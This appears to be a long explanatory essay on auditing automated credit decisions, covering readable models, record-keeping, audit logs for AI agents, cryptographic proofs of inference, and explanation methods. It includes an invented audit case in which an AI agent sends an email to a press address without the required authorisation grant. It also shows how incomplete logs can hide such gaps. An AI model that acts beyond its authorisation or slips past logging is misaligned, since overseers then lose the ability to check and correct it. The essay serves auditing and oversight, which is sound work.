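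Robbins concludes that opaque machine learning should not make decisions that require explanations, such as refusing a loan. Whether a decision requires an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it can do, whether a person or a machine makes it. He would allow opaque systems where little can go wrong. One of his examples is a system that detects signs of cardiac arrest in emergency calls. It recognised 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and was on average 30 seconds faster. Robbins thinks people should judge it on accuracy alone, though he acknowledges a worry that operators might stop trusting their own judgement when it gives no alert.

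The weak point is turning a list of acceptable considerations into a program. The lender's managers could quickly agree that income and missed payments are relevant, but they would not know that the two should carry equal weight, or that either one alone leaves the risk at 35%. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million possible combinations, and no committee could set a sensible risk for each. The managers need data to set the weights and risks, even if they choose every feature themselves.

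The pneumonia case shows the same gap. Any doctor would have listed asthma as an acceptable consideration, but the model used it in the wrong direction. The doctors could recognise this without being able to write a complete formula for the risk of death. People can often identify a bad reason even when they could not have listed all the acceptable ones in advance.

Robbins's argument is stronger for considerations that nobody can judge. He imagines a diagnostic system that relies on a patient's exact eye colour. Doctors could not say whether this was a good reason, but they could test it and, if the link was confirmed, add it to their own rules. Robbins accepts that explanations are useful for such discoveries, but he objects to using an untested discovery to justify a decision about someone.

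Lenders can still use machine learning sensibly. The computer fits the weights of a scorecard, and the managers read them, test anything strange, remove what they cannot defend, and approve the rest before the first decision. From then on the scorecard is a fixed rule, as explicit as one an analyst wrote by hand. Robbins's argument does not count against this procedure, because he is mainly concerned with models that nobody can read.

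### The price of a readable model

Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data with meaningful features, such as income or age. A large trade-off would give lenders a strong argument for using opaque models. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Her team gained much more by reading the results to find and correct errors in the data.

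Rudin's best-known example is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin adds that so many factors make typing errors more likely. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

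People did not write these rules. A computer searched for the list that minimised

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the computer adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. This makes the search much harder, but the result is short enough for anyone to dispute. A reader can see at once that it treats young men differently from young women. German law now bars both age and sex from credit scores, so a lender there could reject such a list without any further testing.

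The evidence on credit is less one-sided than Rudin suggests. Accuracy is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), a 2015 comparison of 41 methods found that ensembles gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC.

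*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. The best, TabPFN-3, had an average AUC of 0.764, and the best gradient-boosting method, CatBoost, had 0.750. In a smaller comparison of four leading methods, TabPFN-3 ranked ahead of the others, but the ranking test did not detect a difference between CatBoost and logistic regression. This is weak evidence that the two perform equally well, because a test on 14 datasets can easily miss a real difference.

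The same researchers also ran an experiment on six large datasets, using default settings and removing defaulters until they made up 15% of the borrowers. Logistic regression scored 0.716, CatBoost 0.770 and TabPFN-3 0.783. Out of a thousand pairs of one defaulter and one reliable borrower, TabPFN-3 would correctly rank about 67 more than logistic regression would, a difference that could matter to a large lender. Logistic regression was better at estimating the overall default rate. Across the 14 datasets its average estimate was almost exactly right, whereas TabPFN-3 underestimated the rate every time, by 1.4 percentage points on average. A lender with a fixed 40% threshold would need to correct for this, which can be done with standard methods.

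TabPFN-3 also leaves less of a rationale than an ordinary neural network. Its developers trained it on artificial tables, and the lender does not train it further. Instead, the lender supplies past borrowers' files with the new application, and the model estimates the risk from them. The lender can say which files it supplied, but none of the model's weights reflect the lender's borrowers, and the lender would have to explain estimates that depend partly on patterns learned from the artificial tables.

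However, logistic regression is not the most accurate model that people can read, and the comparison included no additive models or small rule lists. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a study of additive models, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026), found strong evidence against a general trade-off between performance and interpretability. Billa and colleagues also compared interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Methods designed to produce very compact models took much longer to train, and no method was consistently best for yes-or-no predictions such as default, so a lender has to try several on its own data.

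Hybrid models are another option. One method uses decision trees to find useful combinations, such as a low income and a recent missed payment, and adds them to a logistic regression as extra features. The resulting model captures some of the patterns an ensemble would, and the managers can still read each combination and its weight.

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions the law should forbid an opaque model whenever a readable one performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. This suits credit better at present, because the difference in accuracy between opaque and readable models varies with the data. A regulator that knew the difference could ask whether the extra accuracy was worth losing the stated reasons for each decision. Without such a rule, a lender may never try a readable model.

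### People's reasons are unreliable too

A stated rationale may be inaccurate, because people are often wrong about their own reasons. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them mentioned position when asked for a reason. Similarly, a loan officer who writes "income does not cover the instalments" may have been influenced by the applicant's accent without knowing it.

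In 2018, John Zerilli and three colleagues used findings of this kind to argue that critics apply a double standard. They thought that software should only have to give reasons in everyday terms, as judges do, and that a full account of its internal workings is too much to demand. Zerilli's later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, notes that most research on explainable AI aims to help people assess whether a decision is justified. An account of millions of weights would not help them do that.

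They are right that human decisions are a poor benchmark. By the definition used here, the loan officer's note is not a stated rationale if her real reason was the applicant's accent. Auditors should therefore check her refusals for patterns across many applicants, just as they would with software.

But even an inaccurate human reason has uses that an estimate of 60% lacks. The officer has committed herself to a reason that the applicant can dispute. A manager can ask why she approved someone else with the same income, and she will find it harder to refuse the next person for the opposite reason. A fault in the lender's model also affects everyone who applies, while one officer's prejudice affects only the people she sees. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh have argued against Zerilli and his colleagues that some situations justify stricter standards for software. Lending at scale seems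 to be one of them, especially since the lender can choose a readable model, an option it doesn't have with loan officers.

### Two rulings on systems that learn

Two European courts have restricted software that changes its own rules. In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, France's Constitutional Council, which reviews whether statutes comply with the constitution, upheld a law that allowed public authorities to make automated decisions under certain conditions. An authority must keep enough control over the software and its changes to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the software handled their case. The Council concluded that authorities may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and validation.

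The CJEU reached a similar conclusion in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19) in June 2022. The case concerned a directive that required police units to use "pre-determined" criteria when screening air passengers' booking data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The Court held that this requirement rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review. It added that the opacity of such systems might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone. Górski notes that the judges linked this to the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A passenger who cannot learn why the software flagged her will find it hard to show that the selection was discriminatory.

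Neither ruling bans machine learning outright. A developer can train a model, stop the training, have officials review the result and put that fixed version into use. The model will then apply the same rules until someone changes them. A scorecard made this way could satisfy both courts. A system that adjusted its weights every night without review would fail. So would reinforcement learning that continued while the system was making decisions, unless people approved each change.

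A fixed neural network is harder to classify. It does not revise its own rules, but officials approve it after checking its performance, without being able to read those rules. They would also struggle to give the detailed explanation that the French decision requires. The European judges' explicit prohibition was about systems that change themselves, but their concern about opacity applies to a fixed network too.

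The French ruling applies to public administration and the European one interprets the directive on passenger data, so neither directly covers a private lender. Still, a useful precaution for any lender, based on these rulings, is to have a named person approve each new version of its model, including versions that differ only in their weights.

### Robodebt: a clear rule that was unlawful

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a rule that can be stated in one sentence, and it involved no machine learning. From 2015 the government compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their annual income in tax records. Where it had no better information, it divided the annual figure evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the person had reported, the system calculated an overpayment and the government demanded it back.

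Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Her annual income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. She had correctly reported no earnings while on benefits, but the system treated her as having earned A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights. She then had to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips that were years old.

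The calculation was wrong for anyone whose income varied, as it often does for people moving in and out of work. It was also unlawful, because entitlement depended on what a person had earned in each fortnight, which an average could not establish. Government lawyers had warned about this in 2014, before the scheme began. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and it kept using the method on other people.

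The Australian government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, condemned the scheme in 2023 as "neither fair nor legal".

An auditor who only recalculated the debts would have found that the system applied its rule correctly. To find the fault, the auditor had to compare the rule with the statute, which was easy because the rule was so simple. Once the government conceded that averaging alone could not prove a debt, every debt based only on averaging was in doubt, and nobody had to investigate hundreds of thousands of separate calculations to see why.

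## Keeping records that let a decision be reconstructed

Suppose the refused applicant complains a year later. By then the lender has retrained its model, and the new version adds 0.8 instead of 1.0 for a missed payment. Running her application through the new version gives a risk of 55%, but that doesn't show what the old version produced. To check the refusal, an auditor needs the old model and every input it received on the day of the decision.

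### What to store about one refusal

| Record | Entry for this applicant | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | Declared income of €1,400 a month; a credit report with one missed payment | The applicant; the credit bureau |
| Inputs as the model used them | Low income: 1; missed payment: 1 | The lender's data-preparation program |
| Versions | Version 3 of the model, version 7 of the preparation program | The lender's release system |
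| Output | 0.60 | The scoring program |
| Threshold | 0.40, with the date it took effect and the manager who approved it | The credit department |
| Human action | None: the program refused automatically | The program that issues the letters |

The lender needs to keep both kinds of input. Suppose the applicant had declared €2,400 and the preparation program had misread it as €1,400. If the lender had kept only "low income: 1", a rerun would give a risk of 60% again and wouldn't reveal the mistake. If the lender had also kept the declared figure, the auditor would find that the risk should have been 35% and that the lender should have granted the loan.

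Each record needs to include the threshold for sending cases to human review that was in force at the time, because a lender can change it without changing the model. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a commercial system that answers yes, no or "to be decided", and whose operators can send more cases to human review at any time by moving a threshold.

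If a loan officer takes part in the decision, the lender should also store what her screen displayed, what she changed and when. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, insist on recording what people did, because daily practice often differs from the manual. These records cannot establish whether the officer understood what she approved.

### Running the decision again

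To replay a decision, an auditor runs the stored inputs through the stored version of the model and compares the result with the original decision. For the lender's logistic regression, a pocket calculator is enough. For a neural network, the lender also has to keep the software libraries it used, since a newer release may handle missing values differently.

Language models are harder to replay. Suppose the lender uses one to read applicants' covering letters and recommend a decision. The model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is often sampled at random from the likely ones. The auditor then needs the seed, the number that started the sequence of random choices. Even with the same seed, rounding in the calculations may change the answer.

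Computers store fractions to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1.00 + 0.004 to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that a language model's results change with the order of such additions, with the low-level program that performs them, and with the size and shape of the batch of requests that the server processes together. One applicant's answer may therefore depend on how many other people were using the server. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice.

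If an auditor reruns the model and gets "grant" instead of "refuse", they can't tell whether somebody altered the record or the rounding differed. So the lender should store the full answer as well as what is needed to reproduce it. The auditor can also repeat the run with many different seeds. If the model recommends refusal in only 55 runs out of 100, the original refusal was only slightly more likely than not.

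Solberg's remedy is to convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of addition makes no difference. The converted model always gives the same output for the same input and seed, but that output can differ from the original model's. In a test on the open model Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. A lender would therefore have to use the converted version for its real decisions, because replaying the original model's decisions on it would prove little.

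### Records of the process around the model

Replay can confirm that the model gave 60%, but the fault may lie in how the lender came to use that model. Cobbe and colleagues call a decision process *reviewable* if its records cover everything from the first plan for the system to the investigation of complaints. They took the idea from English administrative law, in which judges mostly examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was the best one. An official must consider all the relevant information, disregard anything irrelevant and get the facts right. Reviewers can check much of this for software without understanding the model, by looking at which features the developers chose, which data they trained it on and which facts about the person the model received.

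The framework has four stages, and the lender would keep different records at each:

- **Commissioning:** why it wanted the system, what it bought from whom, and any assessment of the likely effects.
- **Model building:** where the data came from, which features and methods the developers tried and abandoned, and how the model performed in tests.
- **Decision-making:** the entries for each application, the staff's instructions and training, and what happened after each decision.
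- **Investigation:** earlier audits, their findings, and what the lender disclosed to whom.

The most revealing document in the Robodebt scheme was a warning from government lawyers. It dated from the commissioning stage, so a log of the later calculations would not have contained it.

The model-building records should include the lender's definition of fairness. ProPublica judged COMPAS by how often it wrongly labelled people of each race as high-risk. Its developers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Cobbe and colleagues note that no system could meet both standards, so a reviewer needs to know which standard the developers chose and why.

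If an organisation stores everything, reviewers may be unable to find what matters, and a file of every applicant's income and debts is dangerous if it leaks. Cobbe and colleagues recommend choosing which records to keep based on who is likely to demand an account and what that person could understand. They also want organisations to log who looks at the records. However, a lender that decides in advance what will be relevant may leave out whatever would embarrass it. A regulator could reduce this risk by setting a minimum list of records to keep.

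### Records of what AI agents do

The lender's model only produces a number. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that also takes actions such as searching databases, sending emails or making payments. It may take dozens of steps and pass work to other agents, so a single entry with inputs and an output is not enough. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five conditions that the records must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict.

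| Dimension | What the auditor must establish | How the records can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | The log includes a database search but neither the search terms nor the results |
| Lifecycle coverage | The circumstances | The log includes a sent email but not the earlier draft that a policy check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied | The policy requires prior approval, and the log has no field for approvals |
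| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible | The log names the agent that acted but not the agent that gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the records are trustworthy | Staff can edit the entries without leaving a trace |

Nian and colleagues use separate measures for how much of the evidence exists and how good it is. If an agent takes 100 relevant actions and its log covers 95 of them, the coverage is 95%. But if each entry contains only half the necessary fields, an auditor will still struggle to reconstruct any of those actions.

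They also prove that if a policy depends on a piece of information that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log covers. Suppose the lender promises that an officer reviews every estimate between 40% and 45%. If its software has no field for the officer's name or decision, an auditor can't use the log to check that promise, even if every entry is accurate. The lender needs to add the field before the system goes into use, because nobody can add it to past records later.

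Delay is a poor reason to leave such fields out. Nian and colleagues cite a test of Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's actions, checks them against policies and writes a protected record. Across 1,000 actions, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

### The email that nobody had authorised

Zhao works through an invented case to show how an auditor would use such records. A firm has an agent that summarises legal documents and emails them, and the firm claims that "a person approves every external email". This is too vague to check, so the auditor first restates it with a specific policy and scope: every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7.

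Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a grant before the agent sends the email. A grant is a permission issued by a separate authorisation server, and it must name the recipient and include the attachment's hash. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the code. The auditor gets a log each from the agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through.

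The rule for the verdict is strict:

- The claim is **contradicted** if the records establish that at least one email broke the policy. If the breach consists of a missing grant, the log of grants must be complete for the relevant period.
- It is **supported** only if there is evidence that the records cover every email in the period, and every one of them complied.
- Otherwise it is **undecidable**, and the auditor must name the missing record.

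One email passes easily because the server recorded a user's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway delivered it a second later to the approved recipient with a matching hash.

On 6 March the agent sent a document to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the user in the chat window, and the gateway recorded the delivery, but the authorisation server's log has no grant for it. The policy required authorisation from a server that the agent does not control, and the confirmation shows only that the agent's own interface registered one under the user's account. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the firm's claim for the whole month, though the user may still have wanted to send the document.

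For another email, the server's log for the relevant hour was lost when the firm moved its data. The auditor finds no grant, but one may have been lost with the log, so reporting a breach would be wrong. She records the email as undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate failure.

If a lender claims that every refusal in March had an estimated risk above 40%, one authentic refusal at 38% is enough to contradict it. To support the claim, the auditor must also rule out refusals missing from the lender's list. If the lender requests a credit report for every application, the auditor can check the list against the credit bureau's own record of those enquiries.

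### Altered records and missing records

Signed logs protect the *integrity* of records, meaning that nobody has altered them, but do not establish that the records are complete. Software companies nevertheless often offer such logs as proof that an audit trail is reliable.

In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the one before it. If somebody changes the entry for the refused applicant, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in the next entry. The lender can also sign the entries digitally, so that anyone can check they came from the holder of a particular key. But the lender holds that key, so it could rewrite the chain from the applicant's entry onwards and sign it again. To guard against this, it can deposit the latest hash with an outside party at regular intervals. A rewritten chain would not match the deposited hash.

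None of this reveals an event that the lender never logged. In Zhao's email case, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the same account. The fourth may have come from the agent or from a person using that account, so the auditor cannot tell whether the agent broke the policy.

Zhao proves that the problem is unavoidable when the auditor has only the operator's records. Two lenders could have identical signed logs of three refusals, all above 40%. The first refused only those three people, but the second also refused a fourth, at 30%, and left her out of its log. An auditor who reads only the logs must give both lenders the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong for the second, so the verdict on both should be "undecidable". Better cryptography on the same logs would not help the auditor tell the lenders apart.

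Zhao also cites a 2026 experiment by Dai and colleagues, who inserted 28 omissions and false entries into the records of software that runs an agent. The software's own hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. This suggests that an organisation with limited money should buy a second, independent log before stronger signatures. Two matching logs can still be wrong, as when the bureau and the lender have both faithfully recorded a missed payment that was someone else's.

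### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

If a lender keeps its formula secret, applicants cannot tell whether it applied the same formula to everyone. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way to check this without revealing the formula. The goal is *procedural regularity*, meaning that an organisation makes its decisions under an announced set of rules and applies them consistently.

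The first tool is a cryptographic commitment. The lender combines its formula and threshold with a long random number, computes a hash of the whole and publishes it, perhaps in a newspaper so that nobody can dispute the date. The hash reveals nothing about the formula. The random number prevents guessing. If the hash covered only a secret threshold, anyone could hash 1%, 2%, 3% and so on until one matched. If a court later orders disclosure, the lender hands over the formula, threshold and random number, and the court recomputes the hash. It won't match the published one if the lender has since replaced a discriminatory formula with a neutral one.

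To show that it used the formula it committed to, the lender also needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Roughly, a program turns the calculation into a large set of equations, and the checker tests random combinations of them. If any step is wrong, the test almost certainly fails. Extra random numbers hide the values in the calculation. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* outlines a protocol that combines commitments and zero-knowledge proofs in a public log, which lets anyone verify that all the decisions followed the same policy.

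In the loan case, the procedure would be as follows:

1. Before accepting applications, the lender publishes a commitment to its weights and threshold.
2. For each applicant, it publishes a commitment to her inputs and gives her the means to open it.
3. It publishes a proof that the committed formula, applied to the committed inputs, leads to a refusal.
4. The applicant checks that the inputs are hers and that the proof is valid.

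The proof would be simple. A risk above 40% corresponds to a total above −0.405 on the model's internal scale, so the lender would only have to prove that the sum of three secret numbers, which is 0.4 here, exceeds another secret number.

Kroll and colleagues state that a consistent rule may still be a bad one. Robodebt, for example, could have produced a valid proof for every debt. The proof also does not check the inputs, so it would still be valid if they wrongly included a stranger's missed payment.

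### How far the proofs now scale

Proving a run of a modern language model is much harder, but progress has been fast. In tests reported in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove a single run of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Solberg's system proves a run of 4,096 tokens through the 32-billion-weight Qwen model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Across the models tested, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the run itself, and one for 4,096 tokens costs about 6 cents. However, these proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a secret model, and recommends the system for models whose weights are already public.

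Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, keeps the weights secret and works on a far larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion for each token. FlashProve needs 70 to 95 times the computation of an ordinary run, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for customers to check that an answer came from the promised model. Without such a check, a dishonest provider could charge for an expensive model and run a cheap one, as Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*.

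Solberg, whose own system is an alternative to FlashProve, reports three limits of FlashProve that would matter to an auditor: each proof covers a single token by default, random sampling is not checked, and a reply that someone has cut short passes as complete. A lender could therefore remove "but the missed payment may belong to someone else" from the end of a recommendation without invalidating the proof.

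Researchers are also working on proofs about training, which could eventually show that a lender built its model from the files it named. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested one method on models with up to 13 billion weights. Its proofs covered a 512-token sample and took up to 131 seconds. Committing to the model took about two more minutes per billion weights.

A company is unlikely to prove every answer from a large language model at 40 to 95 times the normal cost, but it could afford to do so for a few thousand important decisions. Cost is hardly an obstacle for a scorecard. A lender that wants to keep its scorecard secret could offer such proofs with existing methods, and a regulator could reasonably ask why it doesn't.

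### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) imposes the same duty on deployers, such as the lender. Other EU or national laws may set a different period, and regulated financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation required by financial services law. For credit scoring, these duties start in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules.

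If a lender outside financial regulation keeps its records for only six months, an applicant who complains after a year might find that everything has been deleted. Her only argument would be that six months was too short for the system's purpose. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumer credit applications and the information they used to evaluate them for 25 months, and Colorado's new law requires three years of compliance records. A European lender can't keep everything forever, because the GDPR forbids storing personal data for longer than necessary.

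The Act is also vague about what to log. It gives a list only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified it. As Zhao observes, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, so a lender could comply and still be unable to support what it tells its customers.

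Technical standards should eventually supply the details, but they were unfinished at the end of September 2026. The international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. A draft for AI agents from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical rules for the internet, requires logs that reveal tampering. The draft's minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A firm could therefore follow the draft and still lack the information the auditor needed in the email case.

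### What a complete record leaves out

When written rules determine a decision, a record of how they were applied can also contain the reason for it. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) describes software that uses such rules to choose between ways of carrying out a request, such as which service may process a dataset. For each choice, the software stores a "decision artifact" with the rules in force, the options it considered and the rule that eliminated each rejected option. In tests on a public library of server-management rules, an auditor could derive every decision again from its artifact alone. The artifacts were enough to answer all six of Chernov's audit questions, while an ordinary log was enough to answer two.

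The lender can keep an equally thorough record of its refusal. It can store the applicant's original inputs, match them against the credit bureau's log, and prove that version 3 of the model turned them into 60%. But the record will end with a weight of 1.0 for a missed payment, which nobody at the lender chose. If the model is a neural network, the record will end with millions of weights that nobody can read. If a language model recommended the refusal, the lender can also keep the reasoning text, signed and dated. The signature would help show that the text hasn't changed since the lender signed it, but not that the model reached its recommendation for those reasons.

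## Explaining a single decision so that it can be challenged

If the lender replaces its logistic regression with a neural network, it needs a post-hoc method to explain a refusal. The usual methods, Shapley values, LIME and counterfactual explanations, run altered versions of the application through the model and compare the estimates. They can give the applicant different reasons for the same refusal even when each describes the model correctly, and they are better at showing her what to check than at proving that the refusal was wrong.

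Suppose the network estimates the risk of default as follows:

| | No missed payment | One missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary income | 10% | 30% |
| Low income | 20% | 60% |

A low income alone adds 10 percentage points, and a missed payment alone adds 20. Together they add 50, which is 20 more than the sum of their separate effects. The methods differ mainly in how they treat those extra 20 points.

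### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of joint work among the contributors. SHAP, a popular method from 2017, treats features as the contributors. It divides among them the difference between the estimate for the applicant and the estimate for a reference applicant, whom the lender has to choose.

Suppose the reference applicant has an ordinary income and no missed payments, which gives a risk of 10%. The program replaces this applicant's features with the real applicant's, one at a time, and records how many percentage points each change adds to the risk. The amount a change adds can depend on the order, so the program tries every order and averages the results for each feature.

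| Order of the changes | Points added by low income | Points added by missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 10 (from 10% to 20%) | 40 (from 20% to 60%) |
| Missed payment first | 30 (from 30% to 60%) | 20 (from 10% to 30%) |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 20 | 30 |

For n features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in the set. v(S) is the model's estimate when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The second bracket is what feature i adds once the features in S have changed. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Here n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1, and 0! is 1. With two features, each share is ½, so income gets ½ × 10 + ½ × 30 = 20. With 20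 features the program would need more than a million estimates, so in practice it uses a sample of them, or a shortcut for particular kinds of model, such as decision trees.

The two values add up to 50 points, the whole difference between 10% and 60%, so it is easy to misread each one as the amount the applicant's risk would fall if that fact alone were corrected. Without the missed payment, the model's estimate is 20%, not the 30% left after subtracting 30 points from 60%. With her income corrected, it is 30%, not the 40% left after subtracting 20 points. Either correction would have brought her below the lender's threshold. The Shapley values understate both effects because they split the extra 20 points between the two facts.

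The values also depend on the reference applicant. If that person has a low income too, the starting point is 20%, and the values become 0 for income and 40 for the missed payment. If the reference applicant instead has an ordinary income and a missed payment, the values become 30 and 0. All of these calculations are correct, so a lender that wanted to name income as the main reason could choose a reference applicant that gives that result. An auditor should therefore ask which reference the lender used and when it chose it. SHAP programs usually average over a sample of past applicants, which makes the choice harder to notice.

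### LIME

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It imitates the model near one applicant with a formula simple enough to read:

1. The program generates altered versions of her application.
2. It runs each version through the model.
3. It gives more weight to the versions that are most like her own.
4. It finds the linear formula that best fits the weighted results. The numbers in that formula are the explanation.

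In the loan case there are only four possible versions. If her own application has a weight of 1, those with one change ½, and the one with two changes ¼, the best formula is

risk ≈ 1.1 + 23.3 × low income + 33.3 × missed payment

For the applicant, the approximation gives 57.8%, close to the model's 60%. For someone with neither problem, it gives 1.1% instead of the model's 10%, because the fit puts less weight on cases that are less like the applicant's.

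The developer decides how quickly the weights fall. If all four versions have equal weight, LIME gives 20 and 30, the same as the first set of Shapley values. If versions with more changes have almost no weight, it gives nearly 30 and 40, the effects of correcting each fact on its own. With many features, LIME has to draw its altered versions at random, so two runs on the same application can produce different explanations.

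### Counterfactual explanations

A program that generates counterfactuals looks for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. It minimises the distance between the real application x and an altered one x′, while keeping the risk for x′ at or below 40%.

Either of two changes meets the condition here on its own. The risk is 20% without the missed payment and 30% with an ordinary income. To say which change is smaller, the developer has to decide how much extra income equals one missed payment, and there is no obviously right answer. Developers often also limit the search to things people can change. The applicant can't undo a past missed payment, so a program with that limit would list only her income.

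| Method | Question it answers | What the lender must choose | Result for this applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | How much did each feature contribute to the difference from a reference applicant? | The reference applicant or applicants | Income 20, missed payment 30 |
| LIME | Which simple formula best imitates the model near her? | How to generate and weight the altered versions | Income 23.3, missed payment 33.3 |
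| Counterfactual | What change would have reversed the decision? | How to measure the size of a change, and which changes to allow | No missed payment, or an ordinary income |

### How often explanations disagree

Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% said they had come across disagreement between explanation methods in their daily work.

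*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them quite differently, with a correlation of 0.43, where 1 would mean the same order. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Averaging the two rankings would not help, because it would produce a third that neither method supports. *XALIGN* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME sometimes disagree even on whether a given range of values raises or lowers the estimate.

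The way a lender prepares its data can also change the explanation. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, kept the model fixed and grouped one continuous feature into bands, much as the lender turns €1,400 a month into "low income". Depending on the test, SHAP values changed substantially in 45% to 94% of individual cases, even though the predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of features across all cases hardly changed. A lender's explanations could therefore look stable on average while those in individual letters depend on where it drew the bands. SHAP's values changed more than LIME's, but LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent when Patel repeated the same calculation.

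Explanations also vary between models that make the same decision. Across 20 datasets, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examined pairs of models that made the same prediction for a person. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the three most important features differed, and in 8.0% all three did. If the lender replaced one model with another, the applicant might be refused again for what looked like a new reason.

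These figures don't show how many explanations are false. Two methods may give different results because they measure different things, and two models may really rely on different features. But a refused applicant who receives a single list of reasons can't tell whether another reasonable method would have produced a different list.

### What mathematicians have proved about attribution

Some of these problems would remain with perfect software. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, studied rankings of features that carry overlapping information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. They proved that no ranking can have all three of these properties:

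- it is faithful, meaning that it matches what each model relies on,
- it is stable, meaning that it stays the same when the developer retrains the model,
- it is complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order.

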